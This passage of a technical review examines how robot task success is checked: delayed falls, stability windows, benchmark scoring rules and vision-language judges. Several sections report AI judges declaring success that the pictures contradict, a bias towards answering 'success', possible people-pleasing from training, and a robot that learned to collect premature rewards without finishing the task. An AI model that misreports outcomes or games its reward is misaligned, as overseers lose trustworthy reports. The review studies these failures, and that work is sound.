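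Key frames offer some protection if a second check reviews them before the robot reports success. This works well for inspections. If the task was to read the date on a can and put the can back, a stored picture of the date is good evidence that the robot looked. For a pour, the frame may come too early and show a full spoon above the bowl, which doesn't prove that the robot emptied it. If the system misses an event, it stores no frame of it, and it may already have discarded a frame from early in the task.

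Compressing the record can also lose the count of repeated actions. MemoryVLA is another policy with memory, and once its storage is full, it averages neighbouring entries that are very similar. It scored 14.9% on AliasBench, while a simpler method using four spaced-out frames scored 28.1%. Lian and colleagues suggest that the averaging may have merged moments that look alike but require different actions. Three presses of the same button are such moments, so a completion check should have its own uncompressed copy of the pictures.

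### Keeping the count outside the model

A counter in ordinary code keeps an exact number. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code*, use one in HyMeS, a system that steers a memoryless policy. Their program stores the plan, the current stage and the number of completed repetitions. At regular intervals, it tests whether the current stage is complete, using a proprioceptive rule and a vision-language judge that receives up to five recent frames. A test is positive if either indicates completion. Once three of the last five tests are positive, the program updates the count, moves to the next stage and starts a new tally.

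The vote filters out brief errors. If each test had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, three or more tests in a given set of five would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But real errors tend to come in runs. If the hand blocks the camera for the whole period, the judge may make the same mistake in all five tests.

In one real-robot task, a card shown at the start gave the number of times to press a button. The policy succeeded in 7 of 15 trials on its own and in 11 of 15 with HyMeS. In one failure, the hand shook near the button and accidentally pressed it a second time. In another, the program did not recognize a shallow press as complete. The counter adds correctly, but its count will be too low if the program misses an accidental press or a shallow one that registered on the button.

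Zhao and colleagues also measured how much that test matters. On six simulated tasks, they kept the policy the same and changed only the evidence the program used to decide whether a stage was complete. Full-task success fell by 21.7 percentage points when the program used only the visual judge and by 8.4 points when it used only proprioception. This is still a measure of task success, but it is the most direct evidence in these studies that better completion evidence helps. Before the experiments, they had to correct some of the benchmark's success rules, which could count failed attempts as successes.

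When an object gives its own signal, such as a bell's ring or a scale's reading, counting that signal is usually safer than counting the robot's movements. A robot that has to weigh a pepper can store the scale's reading, which also shows that something was on the scale.

### Judging the whole video

A vision-language judge can look for the event afterwards if it receives the whole recording instead of just the last frame. A wrong early entry in the robot's own record then won't affect its judgment, provided the judge doesn't receive that record. None of the experiments above compares full-video and last-frame judging on the same attempts, so it isn't clear how much the full video would reduce false successes.

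The judge also needs enough frames. Suppose a robot presses a button for 0.4 seconds during a one-minute video. If the software passes eight evenly spaced frames to the judge, they are 7.5 seconds apart, and the chance that one of them shows the press is 0.4 / 7.5, or about 5%. To be sure of including the press, the software would have to pass a frame at least every 0.4 seconds, or about 150 in all. To count several presses, the judge also needs frames from between them, because two quick presses may otherwise look like one long one.

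Shaking is harder still, because a bottle that moves up and down twice a second is at the same height every half second, so at two frames a second it appears not to move. The software needs more than four frames a second to follow the motion. To save work, it could use the joint readings to find when the arm moved back and forth, then pass every frame from that period to the judge. Those frames can show whether the bottle was in the hand.

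## Objects that fall, slip or spill after the check

Even a recording of the whole attempt ends when the check runs. A cup balanced on the rim of a box at that moment can pass the check and fall to the floor a second later.

### What can happen once the gripper opens

A badly placed object can look well placed while the gripper still holds it. A cup placed too far over the edge of a shelf stays there until the gripper opens, and then falls. An object released 5 cm above its resting place lands after 0.1 seconds, and a 75 cm fall from a table to the floor takes 0.4 seconds. An object may also stick to a finger, for example because the surface is damp or the fingertip is soft, and the withdrawing hand then drags it out of place or tips it over.

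A stack topples when the centre of mass of its upper part is no longer above the surface that supports it. Close to the balance point, this starts so slowly that a single picture shows nothing wrong. For a slim upright object of height L that tips over its bottom edge, the tilt past the balance point grows roughly as

θ(t) = θ0 · cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(2L / 3g),

where θ0 is the tilt past that point at the release, g is the acceleration of gravity, and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. For a 24 cm object, τ is about 0.13 seconds. If the object starts 0.1 degrees past its balance point, it is 2.5 degrees past it after half a second and 10 degrees past it after 0.7 seconds. Starting a hundred times closer to balance delays the 10-degree mark only to 1.3 seconds. An object of this size that is going to topple on its own will therefore nearly always do so within a second or two.

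Rolling takes longer. On a table that slopes by half a degree, a solid cylinder moves only 7 mm in the first half second and needs about 3 seconds to roll 30 cm, even without resistance.

Slip in a grasp depends on friction. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold an object of mass m if

2μN ≥ mg,

where μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ = 0.5, a 600 g object needs about 6 N from each finger. If the grip is slightly too weak, the object may creep downwards for some time before it drops.

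Simulators can hide this problem by making objects too light. *Faster and Better?* found that the RoboTwin code uses a default mass of 10 g in more than 60% of the places where it creates a movable object. Two fingers can hold an object that light with 0.1 N each. In another benchmark, LIBERO, realistic masses reduced a policy's success at putting a mug in a microwave from 94% to 60%. Slipping may not explain the whole drop, because the policy had learned its movements with light objects.

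Other changes can take minutes. A cracked cup leaks, a folded towel slowly opens, and a brush pushed into a tight tube springs back out. The robot can also undo its own work by hitting the first object with its elbow when it returns with the next one.

Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) found signs of such damage when they ran several policies in sequence in *ManiSkill-HAB*, a simulated benchmark for household tidying. Taking the first item out of a fridge disturbed the other items so much that the robot succeeded far less often with the second. In two other tasks, whole sequences succeeded less often than expected from the success rates of the separate steps. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that the robot disturbed objects it had already placed.

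### Failing at the check or disturbed later

A better check could catch a stack that is already toppling, either by measuring motion or by waiting. Song and colleagues found a simulator rule that accepted such stacks in mid-fall. If the arm knocks over a well-placed cup two minutes after the check, no sensor reading from the time of the check could have revealed that failure.

Whether a delayed failure counts as a false success depends on how the goal condition is worded. A cup wobbling on the rim meets the condition "the cup is within the outline of the box" but not "the cup rests in the box". A report of success is false from the start under the second wording, but under the first it is true when the robot makes it and becomes false a second later when the cup falls. For the cup that the arm knocks over later, the report was true under either wording. The next step, however, depends on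 a condition that specifies a time, such as "the cup is in the box when the lid closes", and a check run ten minutes earlier cannot confirm that.

### How the risk changes over time

Let λ(t) be the failure rate at time t after the check, meaning the fraction of the remaining good placements that fail per second. In a short interval dt, a fraction λ(t)dt of them is lost. If the goal condition held at the check, the chance that it still holds at time T is

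S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 of every 100 objects a robot places will fall by themselves, on average 2 seconds after release, and that the fall times are exponentially distributed. The number yet to fall t seconds after release is 6 · e^(−t/2). Assume that the check rejects every object that has already fallen.

| Time of the check | Objects that fall later | Share of passed objects that fall later |
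|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 4.7 | 4.7% |
| 3 seconds | 1.3 | 1.4% |
| 10 seconds | 0.04 | 0.04% |

Waiting helps here because the failure rate drops as the bad placements fall. Among objects still in place, the rate drops from 3% per second at the start to 0.7% after 3 seconds. Waiting 3 seconds for each of 100 objects takes 5 minutes in total. Waiting 10 seconds for each takes almost 17 minutes but catches only about one more fall.

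Now suppose an arm working nearby knocks over 1% of the placed objects per minute. Over ten minutes, S(T) is exp(−0.1), so about 9.5% of the objects are lost. Waiting 10 seconds before the verdict doesn't change this number, because the rate stays the same.

With a leak, the failure rate starts at zero and rises later. If a bottle loses 2 ml a minute and the task allows a loss of 40 ml, the goal condition holds for 20 minutes, so the bottle passes checks at half a second, 3 seconds and 10 seconds.

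### Scoring rules that count the first good moment

Some benchmarks don't check whether the goal condition continues to hold after it is first met. Metaworld's *Evaluation*, part of the documentation for a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, defines success as meeting the condition at any point in an episode, not just at the end. Its sample code ends the episode at that point, so it doesn't show what would have happened next. Tests on real robots have used the same convention, such as counting a bowl as lifted if it rises more than 5 mm at any moment.

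ManiSkill, a simulation platform, lets the episode continue after a success and records whether the task was successful at any point ("success_once") and whether it was successful at the last step ("success_at_end"). According to the documentation, researchers typically report "success_once".

That choice is defensible when the aim is to compare learning methods. If demonstrations end as soon as the task is done, a policy trained on them never learns what to do afterwards, and a score taken at the end partly measures aimless movement. But it is a poor choice if the result has to last. ManiSkill's rule for standing a peg upright requires the peg to be within about 4.6 degrees of vertical and its centre within 5 mm of the right height. The rule does not check speed, so a peg that swings through upright and falls over on the other side can meet it for an instant.

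Shukla and colleagues reported both measures for robots that had to pick up household objects. They trained two kinds of policy by trial and error, one for all objects and one for each object separately, and a third kind by imitation. Each episode lasted 200 steps. The table shows the results for one group of tasks as percentages of all episodes.

| Policy | Success at any point | Success at the end | Exceeded the force limit after success | Dropped the object after success |
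|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all objects | 71.6% | 59.1% | 12.2% | 0.3% |
| One for each object | 81.8% | 73.4% | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| Imitation | 61.1% | 59.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The first policy loses 12.5 percentage points between the two measures, nearly all of them because the robot bumps into things after the pickup. The benchmark adds up the collision forces over the whole episode and counts a failure once the total passes a limit. Very few objects fell. Drops were more common in a task where two of the three objects start in a fridge. There, the policy for a cracker box succeeded at some point in 52.0% of episodes. In 2.1% of episodes, or about 4% of its successes, it dropped the box afterwards and did not recover it.

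Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, tested more directly whether a success lasts. The SPECOLA tool checks a simulated robot's behavior against written requirements, including some about time. In one LIBERO task, the robot puts two mugs on two plates, and the benchmark normally ends the episode at the first success. They reran 47 successful episodes of the policy OpenVLA-OFT and let the policy act for one more second. The goal condition held for that whole second in only 16 episodes. In one episode, a mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again by 26.5 mm.

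The other 31 episodes were not necessarily failures. The condition may have lapsed briefly while the robot was still adjusting a mug, and a robot that stops as soon as the condition is met would not have made those movements. Mensah and Kress-Gazit conclude only that some verdicts came too early and that some episodes may deserve to count as failures.

### Narrow passes and a dropped juice carton

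SPECOLA also reports the margin by which an episode passes or fails. If m(t) is the margin at time t, positive when the condition holds and negative when it doesn't, the margin over a window of length w is

min m(t′) for t − w ≤ t′ ≤ t.

The worst moment in the window therefore determines the result. In a task where the robot puts a chocolate pudding in a basket, one episode passed by 0.056 mm and a similar-looking one failed by 14.9 mm. The best placement passed by 57.9 mm.

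A team could use the margin to choose which episodes to review or watch for longer, since the slightest slide would have reversed the pudding's 0.056 mm pass. But a narrow margin does not mean that the object is about to fall. In the mug task, all five of π0.5's failures missed the threshold by less than 4 mm, and both mugs were resting on their plates each time.

Waiting also does not help when the goal condition omits how the object should reach its place. In the fridge task with the falling juice carton, *Faster and Better?* added a requirement that the robot remove the drink in a controlled way. The standard policy's success rate fell from 35% to 31%, while the rate for a version that skips some computation to run faster fell from 19% to 9%. More than half of the faster version's reported successes were false, compared with about one in nine for the standard policy. A stability window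 would have passed these cartons, because a carton lying on the floor stays out of the fridge.

A similar error occurred in another task when the robot knocked a bottle off the table without ever grasping it, and the bottle rolled into the target area of a bin. The researchers then also required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell. The standard policy's success rate stayed at 24%, while the rates of the three faster versions fell from 26–28% to 22%, which moved the standard policy from last place to first.

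### How long the result should hold

A stability window requires the goal condition to hold continuously for a set time. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses different windows for different simulated tasks. *RoboMorpher* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) requires a simulated robot to keep a valid grasp for 15 consecutive physics steps when it lifts an object, which is 0.06 seconds at 250 steps a second. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies how real robots recover from mistakes, and a person judges the results from video.

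| Source | Task | Required time |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Solving a Rubik's cube; arranging a bookshelf | 0.5 seconds |
| Chen and colleagues | Tower of Hanoi; taking a wooden puzzle lock apart | 1 second |
| Chen and colleagues | Assembling the puzzle lock | 2 seconds |
| Chen and colleagues | Hitting targets without harming protected ones | At least 3 seconds after the last required hit |
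| Ge and colleagues | Tabletop tasks such as stacking cubes | 3 seconds after the last correction |
| Lin and colleagues | Lifting an object | 0.06 seconds |

The rules for the waiting window matter as much as its length. In *Embodied Playground*, objects get no extra time to settle once an AI agent declares the task finished, so the agent has to keep the simulation running until the window ends. In *EgoRecovery*, a robot whose cube falls off the stack may try again before the time limit, and the 3-second window restarts after its last correction. The RoboMorpher window can rule out a chance touch but is too short to detect a slow slip, because an object slipping at 5 mm a second moves only 0.3 mm in that time.

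The right length for the observation window depends on how the result could fail. If the object would fall by itself, the window should be several times as long as such falls usually take. In the invented example, where falls take 2 seconds on average, the window must be at least −2 · ln(0.05), or about 6 seconds, to miss no more than 5% of them. For a slim 24 cm object that can only topple, 2 seconds is probably enough.

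For slow drift, the window also has to be long enough for the sensor to notice the movement. Let m be the distance the object can move before the goal condition fails, T the time until the next step needs the result, and δ the smallest movement the sensor can detect. The slowest steady drift that matters has the speed m/T, so the window must last at least

w = δ · T / m.

Suppose an object can slip 20 mm before it leaves the grasp, and the robot has to carry it for 60 seconds. A camera that can detect 2 mm of movement needs a 6-second window. A closer camera that can detect 0.5 mm needs only 1.5 seconds. The same formula works for the leaking bottle. If it can lose 40 ml in the 20 minutes before someone needs it, a scale that can detect a 1 ml loss needs 30 seconds.

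A check with a long window can also reject a successful attempt. Suppose a detector checks for the cup ten times a second and wrongly reports it missing in 2% of the pictures, independently each time. A 3-second window contains 30 pictures, and the chance that the detector finds the cup in all of them is 0.98^30, or about 55%. If a single miss restarts the window, nearly half of the first windows fail although the cup has not moved. Lin and colleagues restart their count whenever a condition fails, which works in a simulator, where exact positions are available. With a real camera, it is better to tolerate an occasional missed detection and restart only if the cup has visibly moved.

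### A sample that leaked into space

NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft, which like the Perseverance rover was not controlled by a learned policy, had a delayed failure of this kind in October 2020. On October 20, it touched the asteroid Bennu with a sampling head at the end of its arm. The head blew nitrogen gas at the ground to drive dust and small rocks inside, where a thin plastic flap was supposed to keep them.

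By NASA's account, the first pictures showed that the touchdown had gone well. Two days later, the team saw in new pictures that particles of the collected sample were drifting away from the head. The head was so full that larger rocks had wedged its flap open.

The team had planned to measure the sample by extending the arm and spinning the spacecraft. The spin would probably have thrown out more material, so they cancelled the measurement, along with a braking manoeuvre, and sealed the head in the return capsule earlier than planned. The capsule landed in September 2023 with 121.6 grams of material, about twice the 60 grams the mission needed. If the team had relied on the pictures of the touchdown and kept to the schedule, more of the sample might have escaped.

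### Release, check for movement and look again

If a task ends with a placement, the robot should open the gripper and withdraw the arm before starting the stability window. This clears the camera's view and shows whether the object stands without support and whether it has stuck to a finger. The bowl-stacking task in the benchmark RoboDojo similarly requires both arms to return to within 15 cm and 20 degrees of their starting positions. Mensah and Kress-Gazit describe an episode in which the bowls were stacked but the arms had not returned, so the stack could still have fallen during the withdrawal. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over.

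A robot that has to carry an object can't release it before checking, so the check should continue until delivery. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) defines a grip loss as an object slipping from a gripper that is still commanded to close, after which the fingers close fully. Unless the object is very thin, a robot can detect this from its gripper readings with almost no extra work. The signal comes too late to prevent the drop, but it can stop the robot from reporting a delivery that didn't happen.

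The check should also require low speed, because speed often reveals a fall before position does. Half a second after its release, the toppling 24 cm object from the earlier example has rotated less than 3 degrees, but its top is moving at about 8 cm a second, so a limit of 1 cm a second would detect the fall.

To measure such speeds accurately, a camera needs enough time between pictures. With a focal length of 600 pixels and the object 1 m away, one pixel corresponds to 1.7 mm. If the software misplaces the object by one pixel in each of two pictures taken 0.1 seconds apart, the measured speed can be wrong by 33 mm a second, which is more than the limit. If the pictures are one second apart, the error is at most 3.3 mm a second.

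The object's speed should stay low for the whole window, because an unstable object can be nearly still for a moment. A rocking cup stops briefly at each end of its swing, and a stack close to its balance point hardly moves at first.

To catch leaks and later knocks, the robot has to look again just before any step that relies on the result. In a simulated kitchen task from *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026), the robot has to clear a work area, deliver an apple and then inspect the area again. If the obstruction has returned, the robot has to put it back in storage.

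The second check only has to cover what the next step needs. Before closing the box, for example, the robot can check that the cup is still inside. If the arm knocks over 1% of placed objects per minute, an object checked ten minutes ago has a 9.5% chance of having been knocked over since. If the robot checks accurately 3 seconds before the lid closes, that chance falls to 0.05%.

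## How vision-language judges decide when the evidence is unclear

In many recent systems, after the robot has withdrawn its arm, waited and taken its pictures, a vision-language judge decides what the pictures show. A good judge is usually right when the cup is in plain view inside the box, but when the pictures are unclear, the verdict depends partly on which answer the model tends to give by default.

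### How a judge arrives at yes or no

A judge often receives the task instruction and only some frames from the recording. RoboJev-27B, an open judge model presented in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from every other available camera. Its prompt gives the order of the frames and defines success as completing the instruction by the end of the attempt, so a dropped or misplaced object counts as a failure.

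A language model gives a score to every word that could come next. RoboJev uses only the scores for "true" and "false", z1 and z0. Apart from two tiny corrections, it turns them into a success probability with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z1 − z0) / T)),

where T is a constant, here 0.9, that Chen fitted on separate recordings to make the probabilities more realistic. The attempt passes if p is at least 0.5. Many other judges write out their reasoning before they answer, but the answer still comes from scores of this kind.

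A preference for "yes" can decide unclear cases without changing the verdict in clear ones, because it works like a bonus added to z1 regardless of the pictures. Suppose the bonus is 1. If the pictures support neither answer, p rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and the judge passes the attempt. If they clearly show a failure, with z1 five points below z0, p rises only from 0.004 to 0.012 and the judge still rejects the attempt.

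Training data can bias a judge toward reporting success. *SOLE-R1* describes a model that estimates a robot's progress from video. In one experiment, a version retrained without real failed attempts gave inflated scores to scenes that only looked close to the goal, such as a gripper hovering near a handle.

The answers a judge can choose from also affect how many failures it catches. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested general-purpose models mainly as judges of software agents that operate websites and desktop programs. On web tasks, the judge caught 47% of failures when it could also answer "partial success", which counted as a failure, and 36% when it could only choose between success and failure. On desktop tasks, the figures were closer, at 63% and 61%. They suggest that training on human approval may contribute to missed failures, because a model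 can learn to please people instead of being accurate.

Even rewording the instruction can change a model's verdict. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models score robot videos from 1 to 5 under several wordings of the same instruction. "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" could get opposite scores for the same video. When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the goal, GPT-5.1 gave 30% of the videos both a failing and a passing score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 16%.

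### Thirteen judges and 2,197 attempts

FailBench, which Navasardyan and colleagues released in September 2026, is the broadest test of such judges so far. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Of these attempts, 1,176 are failures. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and researchers staged or constructed most of the rest. The labels come from the original sources, but Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous.

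They tested 13 models, using the developers' own prompts and settings where available. Models that accept video received the clip, and the others received 32 evenly spaced frames. The table gives the average balanced accuracy over 13 of the 14 sources, because the other source contains only failures. The last column shows the results for one of these 13 sources, in which a person steered a robot arm to assemble and take apart components on a standard test board.

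| Model | Built for | Average | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General use | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General use | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General use | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General use | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General use | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detection | 0.62 | 0.50 |
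| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robotics | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detection | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General use | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detection | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detection | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Even the best model misjudged roughly one attempt in four. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly, where success often depends on whether two parts have made contact, but Gemma scored 0.95 on a source with deliberate grasping and positioning errors.

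All five specialised detectors scored below the general models they were built from. The difference was negligible for Guardian and FailSense, but RoboReward-8B scored 0.62 against its base model's 0.68, and ViFailback-8B scored 0.59 against 0.68. Guardian easily beat its base model on the two sources from its own project. On the other eleven, it averaged 0.60 and the base model averaged 0.64, which suggests that the extra training taught it patterns specific to its own data.

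Published scores can hide this. RoboFAC-7B's reported accuracy was 80.6%, but 79.7% of the test attempts were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have been nearly as accurate.

FailBench does not show how good the newest models are. Its top scorer dates from 2025, and it doesn't include the GPT-6 models or any Claude model.

### The grapes, the apple and the leaning towards success

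Navasardyan and colleagues also checked some of the errors by hand, mostly Gemma's, because they could read the reasoning it wrote before answering. In one attempt, a robot was supposed to put food in a box, but its gripper never closed. From camera 1, the grapes seem to be between the jaws, while cameras 2 and 3 show them still on the table. Gemma received pictures from all three cameras but wrote that the "black grapes are now inside the gripper jaws" and judged the attempt a success.

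In another attempt, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, about 63 seconds into the video. The bowl is empty in every later frame. In the part of its reasoning meant to verify the result, Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl, and it again answered "success".

Sometimes the model's output included the right question but no answer. For a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, it wrote "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" After a failed attempt at stacking, it wrote "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." This test requires evidence of failure rather than evidence of success, so an attempt passes whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

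Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the model tends to judge an attempt successful when the evidence is unclear. They base this on an informal reading of one model's reasoning for a small share of its errors, with no fixed protocol, and say the observations have no statistical support. They also measured the length of the reasoning, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. Harder attempts probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes. But the difference makes it unlikely that the model got these attempts wrong because it stopped reasoning too early.

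Two of the specialised detectors, RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, instead answered "failure" to almost everything. On one source, RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes. General-purpose and robotics models can also be too strict. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed.

Andrade and colleagues measured this bias towards reporting success more systematically, though on web and desktop tasks. All 14 model set-ups they tested were too generous on average. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 96% of the successes but caught only 40% of the failures. GPT-5 accepted 86% and caught 78%, so the stronger model had a much smaller bias. A majority vote over several answers from the same model barely helped, because most of the answers shared the bias.

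One remedy is to question the model in two steps. The model first receives only the task and the starting picture and describes what a good attempt would look like. It then judges the actual attempt against that description. With this change, GPT-5 caught 87% of the failures and still accepted 85% of the successes. GPT-4.1 Mini caught 65% and accepted 92%.

The study also tested both kinds of judge in a simulated robot task, where their feedback steered a policy that had to assemble a stand and hang a wrench on it. The policy completed the task in 24% of trials without a judge, 16% with the ordinary judge and 32% with the two-step judge. The test covered only one task and measured steering, so it is weak evidence of how many false successes the two-step judge would prevent on real robots.

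### Cropping to the part that matters

The evidence that a peg is seated may occupy only a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore added a step before the judge gives its verdict. A model receives the instruction and four frames from across the attempt, but not the outcome, and draws one rectangle around the area that should show whether the task succeeded. The software crops pictures from fixed cameras to that rectangle and leaves pictures from moving cameras whole. The judge then works exactly as before.

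With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, the average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 63 out of 2,166 attempts. If cropping helped and harmed equally often, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.15% of the time. The score rose from 0.693 to 0.800 on one simulated source but fell by 2 to 4.5 points on three of the other sources. On assembly, it rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

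A rectangle that fits tightly around a box may also cut out evidence, such as a cup lying next to it. This could explain some of the 160 spoiled verdicts, though the study does not break them down by cause.

Further tests with Gemma as the judge suggest that cropping helps mostly by removing distractions. Gemma's average was 0.768 with full pictures and 0.787 with cropped ones. It was 0.784 when the software kept the full picture but blacked out everything outside the rectangle, which adds no detail to the part that remains. Enlarging the crop to the size of the original picture gave 0.774, less than leaving it small.

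*Gemini Robotics ER*, Google's developer documentation for its robot-reasoning models, also recommends cropping or zooming in on small or unclear objects before sending a picture. In a related task, reading gauges and other instruments, Graesser and Xu report that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was right 86% of the time, and 93% when it could zoom in and run code to measure what it found.

Cropping cannot add anything the camera did not record. If the full picture looks the same whether the cup is behind the cardboard box or inside it, every crop will too, so the minimum error for identical observations still applies.

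### More cameras, then continuous video

Newer judges receive more of the evidence from the start. In October 2026, Chen tested RoboJev alongside several recent general-purpose models on two sets of attempts. One set came from the SO-101, a robot model that also appeared in RoboJev's training data, and the other came from laboratories and robots that did not. Chen built RoboJev from JEV-27B-VL. The table shows balanced accuracy.

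| Model | Frames from main camera | SO-101 (268 attempts) | New labs and robots (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 | 0.952 | 0.782 |
| JEV-27B-VL | 10 | 0.881 | 0.794 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0.933 | 0.778 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 0.928 | 0.791 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0.919 | 0.739 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 0.925 | 0.744 |

RoboJev's specialised training helped on the familiar robot but gave no advantage elsewhere. The same was broadly true of the specialised detectors in FailBench. The general-purpose models received fewer frames and no images from other cameras, so the table doesn't show which model is best with equal evidence. On 80 SO-101 attempts at two tasks missing from RoboJev's robot training, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored 0.963, compared with 0.925 for RoboJev. FailBench used different recordings, so its 0.77 is not directly comparable with the 0.74 to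 0.79 in the last column, but together these scores suggest that judging unfamiliar robots remains hard for recent models.

It is also unclear how much the final frames from other cameras contribute. In this comparison, only the SO-101 attempts included them, and Chen did not test the whole set with and without them. For one successful attempt to put a ring on a peg, RoboJev estimated a success probability of 0.995 with all three cameras and 0.988 with the front camera alone. For a failed attempt, the figures were 0.022 and 0.026. The front camera evidently showed enough to judge both attempts, so we can't tell from these examples how much the other cameras help when it doesn't.

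On the unfamiliar robots, RoboJev often gave probabilities that were too low. A threshold that works well in one laboratory can therefore be too strict or too lenient in another, and a team should check it on its own labelled attempts.

Google DeepMind has moved from several cameras to continuous video. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, released in April 2026, combines views from different cameras to decide, for example, whether a blue pen is in a black holder. Its single-view and multi-view scores are not comparable, so they don't measure how much the extra cameras help.

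Gemini Robotics ER 2 followed in July. Google says the model detects success from raw video instead of still images, so it can catch spills, slips and misalignments during the attempt. Google also reports that ER 2 detected success more accurately than the other models it compared. In related tests, ER 2 sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. It also found the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error may be small enough for stopping a slow pour, but a cup can fall from a table to the floor in less than half that time.

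ER 2 is still Google's latest model of this type. Parada (2026) announced a newer robotics model in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, but it controls a robot's movements.

### Missing evidence or unused evidence

A judge can be wrong because the pictures don't show whether the task succeeded, or because it fails to use what they show. As with the nearly seated plug, researchers can tell which by checking whether people, a better model or a better prompt can get more verdicts right from the same pictures.

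Some videos certainly lack the evidence needed to judge success. Chen had one person label 200 videos that robot users had published, and for 65 of them this person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. Typical reasons are that an object is outside the wrist camera's view or that the recording stops too early. Evidence is also missing for the targets hidden behind clutter, the cups whose distance a single camera could not show, and brief events that fall between two frames. When RoboJev received only final frames for the unfamiliar robots, the chance that it ranked a random success above a random failure fell from 89% to 78%, so the earlier frames must have contained useful information.

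With both the grapes and the apple, the judge had the evidence it needed but didn't use it. Camera 1 alone would not have provided enough evidence to judge the grapes attempt, but the other two cameras supplied the rest, and the judge still passed it. Two other results support the same explanation. The judge improved when part of its input was blacked out, and it caught more failures from the same screenshots when given the two-step prompt.

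Some of the contradictory scores for reworded instructions may come from ambiguous videos, where a small change in wording could easily change the score. But RoboReward-4B, a much smaller model trained on robot videos, gave contradictory scores for only 9% of the videos, compared with 30% for GPT-5.1, and its average error was less than half as large. The videos must therefore have contained information that GPT-5.1 didn't use. Part of RoboReward-4B's advantage probably comes from familiarity, since the model and the test videos come from the same project.

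*SOLE-R1* comes closest to counting the two kinds of error. The researchers manually reviewed 100 attempts spread across four judges and assigned each failure one main cause.

| Main cause | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER | SOLE-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 14% | 17% | 19% | 34% |
| Object's state unclear from the available views | 11% | 13% | 15% | 29% |
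| Relied on a scene that resembled success | 18% | 20% | 21% | 15% |
| Reported success that the pictures contradict | 42% | 38% | 35% | 9% |
| Other | 15% | 12% | 10% | 13% |

The three general-purpose and Google models most often erred by reporting success when the pictures showed otherwise. These errors were about three times as common as those involving an unclear view, which suggests that failing to use the available evidence is the bigger problem. However, the robots in these experiments learned from the judge's score, which reinforces whatever behaviour the judge passes by mistake. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows the same effect in a nut-assembly task, where the judge reported success too early and the robot learned to collect those rewards without ever completing the task. A robot that doesn't learn from its judge would probably produce fewer such errors. The sample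 is also small, and SOLE-R1's own developers sorted the errors.

Judges may do poorly on contact-rich assembly because the parts are so small that the pictures don't show whether they made contact. Navasardyan and colleagues also suggest that the models may lack knowledge of the particular test board. A majority vote of the three best judges scored only 0.55 on these tasks, and cropping helped little, which would fit the first explanation. But no one has reported how well people do with the same recordings and no other information. If people also score close to 0.60, a better judge won't help much, and the robot needs a closer camera or the force readings that FailBench's judges did not receive.

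## Combining looks, physical tests and waiting in one check

Checking that a robot has done even an ordinary household task may require pictures, a physical test and a wait. Suppose the robot has to put a lidded, opaque container of soup on a shelf.

### Six claims about a container of soup

The goal condition holds only if six claims are all true. For each claim, the check needs an observation that would differ if the claim were false.

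| Claim | What would differ if it were false | Cause of false success |
|---|---|---|
| The container is on the shelf | The side view would show a gap under its base, or no shelf there | Ambiguous camera angle |
| It is clear of the edge | The side view would show its base close to the edge or over it | Ambiguous angle, later fall |
| The lid is closed | The lid would sink under a light press | States that look the same |
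| The soup is still inside | The container would weigh less than at pickup, or the shelf would be wet | States that look the same, later leak |
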